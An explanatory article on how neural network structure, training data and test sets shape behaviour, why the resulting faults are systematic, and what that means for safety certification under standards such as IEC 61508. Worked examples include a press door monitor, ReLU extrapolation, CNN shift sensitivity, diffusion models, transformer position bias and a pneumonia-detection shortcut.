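# How structure, training data and test sets shape what a neural network does, why its faults are systematic, and what this means for certification

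## What a neural network, a systematic fault and a safety case are

A neural network is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, which a computer program sets using examples. Engineers use networks for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down, such as finding a runway in a camera image. The designers choose how the numbers combine, which examples the program uses and which tests the network must pass, but they do not write the rule that turns an image into an answer.

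That becomes a problem when a wrong answer can injure someone. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly observed that networks in medicine, industry and defence had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe enough for more. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020), Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues still expected a real implementation in a safety-critical aircraft system to be extremely difficult. Understanding why requires a little of the mathematics of networks and some vocabulary from safety engineering.

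### A network as a function

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The parameters w, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In the networks discussed here, they stay fixed once training ends. The structure, or architecture, is everything about the function that the designers choose before training: how many layers it has, what connects to what, and which simple operation each unit applies. The structure and parameters together determine the output for every possible input.

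In a toy example, two sensors on the guard door of a metal press each report how far the door is open, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). If they disagree, one of them is broken, and the press should stop. A neural network that takes the two readings as input should output 0 when they agree and 1 when one sensor reads "shut" and the other "open". An output above 0.5 stops the press.

The network has two inputs, a middle layer of two units (a "hidden" layer, because its values are neither inputs nor outputs) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the readings by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last operation is the unit's activation function. University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes, contains whole-number weights for the equivalent logical operation, "one or the other but not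 both":

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f(x; w) = h₁ − 2h₂

| Readings (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here w consists of nine numbers: four weights into the hidden layer (all 1), two hidden biases (0 and −1), two weights into the output (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0. Without the activation function, the units would only multiply and add, so the whole network would compute one weighted sum of the readings plus a constant, and no such sum produces the four outputs in the table.

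### Loss, training and the three data sets

Outside textbooks, developers don't pick the weights by hand. They collect examples with correct answers and define a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Schmidt-Thieme's *Deep Learning* uses the average squared difference for this same four-example problem. If the last weight were −1 instead of −2, the first three rows would still be right, but the fourth would give 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the loss would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25.

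Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. If only the last weight, v, changes and the other eight parameters stay fixed, the loss is (2 + v)²/4 and its slope is (2 + v)/2. At v = −1 the slope is 0.5. Subtracting the slope from v gives −1.5 and reduces the loss to 0.0625. The next step takes v to −1.75 and the loss to about 0.016, and further steps bring v closer to −2. In practice, all the parameters start at random values and change together, and there may be billions of them.

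The loss measures error only on the training examples. If a door is half open and both sensors correctly read 0.5, they agree, so the output should be 0. But h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 1 and the press stops unnecessarily. The network makes this mistake even though its loss on the four examples is zero, because none of them included a half-open door. Performance on inputs outside the training examples is called generalisation, and it is what a user of the network cares about.

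Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters to the training set. They use the validation set during development to choose between versions of the network, for example one with two hidden units and one with twenty, or to decide when to stop training. They keep back the test set to estimate how the finished network performs. The division between the validation and test sets is easy to neglect. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that version was chosen partly because it was lucky on the validation set, so its score there will overstate its performance. This is why Forsberg and colleagues advise preparing the test set carefully and independently of the training and validation sets, which both belong to the design phase.

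Testing every input is rarely possible. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel can take 2²⁴ values, so the number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits. Any set of examples is a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and testing on it gives a statistical description of the network's behaviour.

### Faults, failures and wear

Safety engineers distinguish between a fault and a failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a part's ability to do its job. A failure occurs when the part stops doing that job or does something other than what its users require. A machine can have a fault for years without failing. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, reprints these definitions from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general standard for electronic safety systems.

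IEC 61508 also sorts failures into two kinds according to their cause. For example, the contacts of the relay (an electrically operated switch) that cuts power to the press motor wear a little with each operation, until they eventually weld together and the power stays on. This is a random hardware failure, one whose timing is unpredictable but whose rate is not. A manufacturer with records of thousands of relays can state fairly accurately how many will weld per million operations. Ladkin (2018), who quotes the clauses in *Systematic and random error in systems*, warns that "random" in the standard means that equipment breaks, which is not how statisticians use the word.

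Suppose a programmer does the door monitor's job in ordinary code. The program should stop the press when the readings differ by more than 0.5 in either direction, but the programmer writes the condition as x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 and forgets that the second reading can be the higher one. Every copy of the program has this fault from the day of release and fails whenever sensor 2 reads more than 0.5 above sensor 1. Installing the same program on a new computer does not fix it. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure because it follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like.

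Much of safety practice depends on the difference between random and systematic faults. Bell, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, illustrates it with duplicated components. If one relay fails to open on one demand in a thousand, two independent relays in series will both fail on about one demand in a million. But two computers running the same faulty line of code will fail on the same readings at the same moment, so the second computer gives no protection against that fault.

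Systematic failures also differ in that their probability cannot in general be quantified, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). A developer who has met all the standard's requirements may still claim to have reached the target failure rate. For software, the failure rate on the certificate is therefore based far more on the quality of the work, and on industry's experience of which practices prevent mistakes, than on any count of failures.

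The network's false alarm on a half-open door resembles the fault caused by the wrong line of code, except that the network has no wrong line. Forsberg and colleagues point out that a network whose parameters no longer change gives the same output for the same input. The alarm will therefore recur on every press fitted with those nine numbers, and new hardware will not fix it. Engineers dispute whether all of a network's errors count as systematic, but this one plainly recurs because of the network's design.

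### Hazards, conditions of use and certification

Not every failure is dangerous. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, contrasts a car engine that cuts out on starting with a wheel that comes off at speed. A hazard is a potential source of harm, meaning injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The half-open door causes a failure that reduces the factory's output. If the same kind of false alarm made a car brake hard on a motorway, it would be a hazard.

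IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but doesn't say who decides which risks are acceptable. Ladkin sharply criticises this definition because it would make German roads safe, since Germans kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on the roads when he wrote. Still, the definition explains why engineers in the field argue that a system is "acceptably safe", never simply that it is safe.

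A safety case also covers only the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway, Forsberg and colleagues list weather, geography, time of day, flight scenario and type of sensor among the variables for which developers must set limits. These limits define where the product may operate, as they do for ordinary software, but for a neural network they also determine which examples the developers have to collect.

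How much rigour a developer owes depends on what a failure would do. Standards express this as an assurance level. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and they attach to a safety function, such as stopping the press, rather than to a component. For a protection system that acts only on demand, Bell gives these targets:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
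| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For higher levels, the standard also requires more demanding methods of design and checking, to deal with the systematic failures that the probabilities cannot account for. Civil aviation has its own scale, the design assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

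Certification is an outside body's formal judgement that a product or process meets such requirements. The IEC writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. In aviation, the certifier is a public authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010, and a third should appear in early 2027.

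### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer uses it to persuade a certifier. The argument connects claims to evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test record or a calculation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim.

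Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments. It puts the overall claim at the top and works down to the evidence, the reverse of how people usually argue. Claims appear as "goals" and items of evidence as "solutions". Here is an invented case for the door monitor.

```
+---------------------------------------------------+
| G1 (goal)                                         |
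| The door monitor is acceptably safe for use on    |
| this press in a heated indoor workshop.           |
+---------------------------------------------------+
                          |
                          v
+---------------------------------------------------+
| G2 (goal)                                         |
| The monitor stops the press whenever the two      |
| door sensors differ by more than 0.5.             |
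+---------------------------------------------------+
                          |
                          v
+---------------------------------------------------+
| Sn1 (solution)                                    |
| Test record: 10,000 pairs of readings, no missed  |
| disagreement.                                     |
+---------------------------------------------------+
```

Each arrow means "supported by", and a reviewer will question the arrows as much as the boxes. G2 may not establish G1, because both sensors could stick at "shut" and agree while the door is open. Whether Sn1 establishes G2 depends on how the testers picked the 10,000 pairs. Full GSN diagrams add other symbols, including a rhomboid for the strategy that breaks a claim into smaller ones and a rounded box for context, such as the heated workshop. Kurd and Kelly used the notation to set out their safety criteria for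 networks.

### From requirement to behaviour

In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace G2 to the line of code that compares the difference between the two readings with 0.5. The reviewer can then check that the line handles differences in both directions and that a test exercises it. If the line is wrong, the programmer can correct it without changing the rest of the program.

The toy network also satisfies G2. A little algebra shows that its output is never smaller than the difference between the readings. But no part of the network corresponds to the requirement. The network uses only the sum of the readings, and its right answers come from how the nine numbers combine. Changing the −2 would not correct the output for the half-open door, because h₂ is zero there, but it would alter the output for every pair of readings whose sum exceeds 1.

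The same structure can compute a better function. If the hidden weights are set so that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is h₁ + h₂, the network computes the absolute difference between the readings. Like the first set of weights, this set fits the four examples with zero loss, and it gives 0 for the half-open door. A designer who relies on training to find this function cannot specify it directly, but can add a fifth example with readings of (0.5, 0.5) and the answer 0. This raises the loss of the first set of weights from zero to 0.2 and leaves the loss of the second at zero. The new example steers training away from the first function, but training may still find a third function that fits all five examples.

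ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, describes the change in general terms as development that follows a specification less closely and relies more on observation of data to define the behaviour. The designers of a network choose its structure, data and tests, and each choice affects the behaviour only indirectly. A patient reader can work out what the function does when it has nine parameters but not when it has nine million, so the developer of the larger network must find some other way to fill in the boxes beneath G1.

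## How a network's structure decides which function it learns

Suppose a developer has three training examples, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the first number is the input and the second is the correct answer. At least three small networks with different activation functions fit them exactly. One has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind in the door monitor, and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the distance of x from zero. Another has a single unit that squares its input, and computes x². A third has a single cosine unit and computes (1 − cos πx)/2.

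| Input x | Two ReLU units | One squaring unit | One cosine unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three networks have zero loss, so the training data give no reason to prefer one. Their different outputs at x = 2 come from their structures. A test at x = 0.5 would not distinguish the ReLU network from the cosine network either, because both output 0.5.

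Inductive bias is the tendency of a structure and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A network needs one. Three points are compatible with any value at x = 2, so a method without a bias would have no basis for choosing a value. Designers struggle to pick a bias that suits the task because they usually use a network when nobody knows the task's rule.

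Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found the same dependence in trained networks. The networks extrapolated well, giving good answers beyond the range of their examples, when the activation function resembled the function they had to learn. A two-layer network of squaring units could continue a quadratic curve, but a four-layer one could not, because each further layer squares the result again, producing fourth and higher powers.

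### Outside the range of the training data

The door monitor shows how badly extrapolation can fail. With its first set of weights, it detects every serious disagreement between readings from 0 to 1. But if an electrical fault makes one sensor report 3 while the other correctly reports 0, then h₁ is 3, h₂ is 3 − 1 = 2 and the output, h₁ − 2h₂, is −1. This is far below the 0.5 needed to stop the press, so the press keeps running even though the sensors disagree more than they ever could in normal use. If the faulty reading rises further, the output falls linearly.

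Straight lines of this kind follow from the structure of any ReLU network. For a given input, each unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, with an output of zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This formula changes only where some unit switches. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, each with its own formula f(z) = Vz + a. Such a function is called piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine). Engineers can use these regions to prove properties of a ReLU network by calculation.

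Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the network's output is α(Vx) + a, which changes at a constant rate as α grows.

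Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this means for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. A classifier computes one score fₖ for each class k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fₗ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(fₗ − fₖ))

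The first sum runs over all the classes and the second over all except k. Developers usually read the largest p as the network's confidence in its answer. In the last region on the ray, every score is a straight line in α, and one class's line normally has the largest slope. That class's lead over each of the others grows without limit as α increases, so every exponential in the second sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

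The theorem covers almost every direction unless two classes have identical weights in the final region, which the researchers considered hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help. It makes the top score's lead grow more slowly, but the confidence still approaches 1.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a minimum and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up the pixel values of random noise images before a network assigned some class a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they cut the scaled values back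 to the permitted range, each of the four networks they tested still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

Even without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, compared with 95% on its own test images. An alarm triggered by low confidence would therefore flag few unfamiliar inputs.

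Training can reduce the problem. The researchers added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the version that produced the highest confidence, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that version. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and its test error did not rise. On house numbers, confidence fell to 26%. But it stayed at 76% on photographs of different classes from a related collection, and scaling the noise by a median factor of 45 still produced near-certain predictions.

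The researchers concluded that only a change of structure could remove the fault far from the training data. They also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond only near particular points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding one more class to the classifier. It proves that, in ReLU networks, the extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

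The geometry alone does not determine how far the last region is from the training data, but Xu and colleagues found that this distance makes little difference in practice. They fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained ReLU networks just outside the training range, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the output approaches a straight line at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. Their networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training range.

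The networks extrapolated straight-line targets well only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When one input was constant throughout the training set, or several inputs were always negative, they often extrapolated even a straight line wrongly. The networks did better when the designer built the curved part of a problem into their structure. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the road from there, and then taking the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step of taking the smallest, the trained parts only have to add. On three tasks of this general kind, including shortest paths, suitably built networks predicted well on larger problems than any in their training sets. However, the designer must already know a good deal about the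 rule to build in the right step.

### Convolution and one-pixel shifts

A convolutional network is built on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge on the left of an image also responds to the same edge on the right. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image needs only 27 weights, while a first-layer unit connected to a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 150,000.

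This property, called shift equivariance, means that shifting the input by some distance shifts the layer's output by the same distance, or F(shift(X)) = shift(F(X)) for a layer F. A classifier needs the related property of shift invariance, F(shift(X)) = F(X), because moving a dog a little to the left in an image shouldn't change its label. Adding up an equivariant layer's outputs over all positions gives an invariant total, since a shift moves the outputs without changing their sum.

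Most convolutional networks lose this property when they save computation by keeping only some of the positions in a layer's output. The spacing between the kept positions is called the stride. If a layer's output is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value, starting with the first, the result is 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel so that the output becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1. The same pattern disappears in the first case and fills every position in the second. Signal engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding it requires taking samples at least twice as often as the fastest variation in the signal.

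Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect on six trained networks. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel in position or size, and counted how often the network's top answer changed. When they cut out a square of the photograph and moved the square by one pixel, the answer changed in roughly 5 to 14% of cases. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the answer changed in almost 30% of cases for one network. People could not see the difference between the two versions. The researchers applied the same small change to every image rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

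One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, has a combined stride of 60 pixels in each direction, so its structure guarantees an unchanged answer for only one in 3,600 possible shifts of the image.

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it. Averaging neighbouring values in the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0.5 everywhere (if the pattern continues), so both ways of sampling agree. Designers had mostly stopped blurring because max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, gave better accuracy. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that max-pooling takes the maximum at every position and then discards most of the results, and that a blur can be added between these two steps.

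Zhang tested this on a network that classified CIFAR-10 images and had seen no shifted copies in training. The network gave two random shifts of the same image the same answer 88.1% of the time without blurring and 98.1% with the widest blur. Accuracy also rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. The strongest blur tested improved agreement by 2.1 percentage points for ResNet50, a standard network with 50 layers, while doubling the number of layers improved it by only 0.6 points.

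Azulay and Weiss then tested the blurred networks with their own shifts and found that the answer could still change about 15% of the time for photographs on a black background. Blurring is a complete remedy only when everything after it is linear. To show why, they blur a single spike and sample the result at every second position. The samples are 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the spike and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next, and both add up to 8. If the next unit ignores everything below 5, the first total becomes zero but the second does not. Whether this happens depends on the weights, so a designer cannot rule it out by adding a blur.

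A small network with no stride gave the same answer under every shift and was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as a similar network with stride, but large images require too much computation without stride. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports perfect invariance from a different sampling method. Its tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. A moving camera brings new scenery into the frame, so the result does not apply exactly to an aircraft approaching a runway.

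### Image generators and malformed limbs

Locality and equivariance also explain much about how some networks generate pictures. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains. Developers train it by adding noise to training images and having it estimate that noise.

For a finite training set, the estimator with the lowest possible loss on this task can only reproduce the training images. Given a noisy picture, it would calculate how likely each training image is to be the original, and move the pixels towards an average of the training images, weighted by those probabilities. As the picture came closer to one training image, that image's weight would grow and pull the picture closer still, until the result was a copy. But diffusion models often produce images that are not in their training data, so something must keep them from this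 solution.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best solution available to a network that is local and equivariant. Locality means that the change to each pixel depends only on the patch around it. Equivariance means that the calculation is the same wherever the patch is. Under both constraints, each pixel's value moves towards the values at the centres of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings, wherever those patches are in the training images. The resulting image is a mosaic of small pieces from different training images.

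Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained solution can produce only those two. The constrained solution can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3-pixel patch around it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

The formula requires the training images but no training run. To test it, the researchers started the formula and a trained convolutional network from the same noise and compared the finished pictures. They measured the fit by r², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. For the best-fitting networks, the median was 0.94 for handwritten digits and 0.96 for small pictures of faces. Reported values for clothing and CIFAR-10 were between 0.90 and 0.95. Only the patch size had to be measured from the trained networks. It starts large and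 shrinks to less than about 5 pixels in the later stages.

The shrinking patches explain a well-known fault, which is that the networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. The formula produced the same malformed garments from the same noise. When the patches are small, the pixels in one part of the picture develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. More training pictures of ordinary trousers would probably not help much, because each small patch of a three-legged pair looks like a patch of an ordinary pair.

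This is unusually strong evidence that structure determines behaviour, because the theory predicts individual outputs, including the faulty ones. But it comes from small networks and images of about 32 by 32 pixels. Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which can connect distant parts of a picture. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their unaltered formula to one such model, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the solution that only copies. Where the formula predicted a loose mosaic, the model often produced a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how. A more recent theoretical paper, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), accepts that the mechanism closely matches trained convolutional models picture by picture and looks for a simpler description that depends on fewer details of the training data.

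### Position bias in transformers

Language models use a structure called the transformer, which has a bias about the order of its input. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a new list for each token by taking a weighted average of the tokens' lists, with weights that depend on the lists' content. Most language models also have a causal mask, which limits each token's average to that token and earlier ones.

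The mask gives more influence to the beginning of the text even when the weights do not. Suppose there are three tokens and every layer averages equally over whatever the mask allows. After one layer, the third token's list is one third each of the original three. In the second layer, it averages over three lists that are already mixtures. The first is all token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. Token 1's share of the third token's list is then 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%.

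| Layers | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token's share tends to 100% as layers are added, whatever the text, under mild limits on the size of the network's weights. The proof relies on the fact that softmax, the formula attention layers use to compute attention weights, never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero.

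Transformers usually also contain a position encoding, which adds information about where tokens are. One type subtracts m from a token's attention score for every step of distance, so each layer favours recent tokens. This competes with the pull towards the start of the text. According to Wu and colleagues, the greatest influence after t layers comes from about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, that is about 31 tokens after 20 layers and 62 after 40. Adding layers to make a model more capable therefore also shifts its emphasis towards the start of the text.

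The experiments used small networks that had to find a matching item among eight and report its label. The matching item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training sequences. The trained networks still did better when it came early, and this advantage was larger in deeper networks.

Large language models show a somewhat different pattern, known as "lost in the middle", in which they use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Wu and colleagues reproduced this U-shaped pattern only when they trained on sequences whose answers were always at the beginning or the end, which suggests that the data are partly responsible. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) attributes more of it to the structure. Its calculation includes residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so preserve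 some of each token's own content. In this calculation, the structure alone often produces a U shape, and the first token doesn't necessarily end up with all the influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results closely matched the measured influence of each token, with an average error about 85% lower than that of calculations that left out residual connections or gave them a fixed weight.

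However, the two papers measure different things, influence and accuracy. A token can influence an output without the model retrieving the fact it contains, so U-shaped influence does not prove that structure alone causes U-shaped accuracy. Both papers support the narrower claim that a transformer weights the same sentence differently depending on its position, even before training.

### The preference for simple functions

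The three functions at the start of this section are all smooth or nearly so. The function x² + 10 sin(πx) also passes through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it equals 10.25 at x = 0.5. A network with enough ReLU units could approximate it closely. In practice, networks tend to learn much simpler functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this bias comes from the networks themselves.

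*Neural Redshift* (2024) examined which parts of the structure are responsible by studying networks with random weights, before any training. It measured a function's complexity by how rapidly the output oscillates, what degree of polynomial is needed to describe the function, and how well the table of inputs and outputs compresses. Even with random weights, networks with ReLUs produced simple functions at every depth and size of weight. With other activation functions, larger weights could make the functions more complex.

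The preference for simple functions therefore comes from common components, namely ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation (which rescales the values in a layer). A designer can weaken or remove this preference, and doing so helped networks learn complicated functions such as arithmetic on remainders. Transformers with random weights also produced sequences of low complexity.

Simplicity bias probably helps to explain why a network with millions of weights can generalise from a limited training set. But the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one, for instance if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. The *Neural Redshift* experiments concern the start of training, after which gradient descent changes the weights and the data influence their final values.

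### Whether data matter more than structure

Some researchers argue that structure matters mainly when data are scarce. The usual example is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, so that attention can connect any patch to any other. It has much less built-in locality than a convolutional network, so it must learn from examples what the convolutional network gets from its structure. If it reaches the same accuracy once the training set is large enough, the convolutional network's built-in assumptions were largely a substitute for data.

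Comparing accuracy cannot settle the question for safety purposes, because two networks can score equally on a test set and behave differently elsewhere, as the ReLU and cosine networks do at x = 2. Experiments that test how networks behave on particular kinds of input are more informative, and several of them suggest that the data matters more than the structure.

Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to the ten nearest training images. For the most typical photographs, such as a close-up of a dog's face in the centre of the frame, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer. For the least typical, it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time. This relationship was almost the same in three networks with different structures. All three had the same stride problem, which training on randomly placed crops had largely hidden, but only for images resembling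 those in the training set. The researchers warn that forcing invariance to shifts on every possible input could reduce accuracy when photographers reliably centre their subjects.

In the diffusion experiments, one of the convolutional networks, a U-Net, could in principle combine information from the whole image. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, it behaved as if a patch's location made no difference, except near the edges. On faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, a version of the formula that uses each patch's location fitted its behaviour better. The structure allowed both behaviours, and the data apparently determined which one the network learned. A ResNet limited to a view of at most 17 by 17 pixels could not combine information from the whole image, and its faces were less well formed.

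Wu and colleagues found a similar limit in transformers. When the training answers were always at the beginning or the end, networks with a position encoding learned to favour both places, but networks with just a causal mask learned to favour only the beginning. The training data could only strengthen preferences that the structure already supported.

So the case for data is strongest where examples are plentiful and the structure is flexible, and weakest outside the range of the examples. Suppose a developer trains a ReLU network on a million examples of x² with inputs between −1 and 1. With enough units, the network can fit the curve in that range as closely as needed. Near x = 1 the curve has a slope of 2, and beyond that point the network will continue in roughly a straight line with that slope. Its output will be about 3 instead of 4 at x = 2, and about 19 instead of 100 at x = 10.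 Another million examples from the same range will not change this. The developer needs examples from outside that range or a different activation function.

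## How training data decide what a network responds to

The loss that training reduces is an average over the training examples, also called the empirical risk:

R(w) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, and L is the loss on a single example. Every example has the same weight in the average, however rare or dangerous the situation it shows.

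Suppose a developer trains a runway detector on 1,000,000 images, of which 100 show a runway under snow. If the network gets all 100 wrong with a loss of 3 each, they add only 100 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 0.0003 to the average loss. A change in the weights that lowers the loss on every other image by 0.001 reduces the average by more than three times that amount. Training would make that change even if it doubled the loss on the snow images. But if one in ten landings during a northern winter is on a snow-covered runway, the same errors add 0.3 to the average loss in use, a thousand times as much as in training.

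The developer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each snow image by 1,000, but only after noticing that snow matters and is rare in the data. A large enough network may also fit all million images almost perfectly, but fit the 100 snow images by memorising them, which does not help it with new images of snowy runways.

### Shortcuts and the pneumonia study

Shortcuts are a danger even when examples are plentiful. Suppose half the chest X-rays in a training set show pneumonia, and a small metal marker appears in the corner of 95% of those and 5% of the others. A network that relies only on the marker is right 95% of the time. If it could reach at most 90% from the lungs alone, training will tend to favour the marker. The network that relies on the marker will also score about 95% on a test set from the same source.

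At a hospital where the marker has nothing to do with the disease, it appears on the same share m of sick and healthy patients. The network is then right about a share m of the sick and 1 − m of the healthy. If half the patients are sick, its accuracy is 50% whatever m is.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in real data. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on X-rays not used in training.

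They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
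| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, much higher than on those of either hospital alone. The pooled score can be higher because the pooled set also contains pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. In roughly 73% of the pooled pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, and guessing at random would rank half of those pairs correctly. Ranking the pairs this way would give an AUC of about 0.86 without using the lungs at all. The researchers tested a model that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital, and it scored 0.861.

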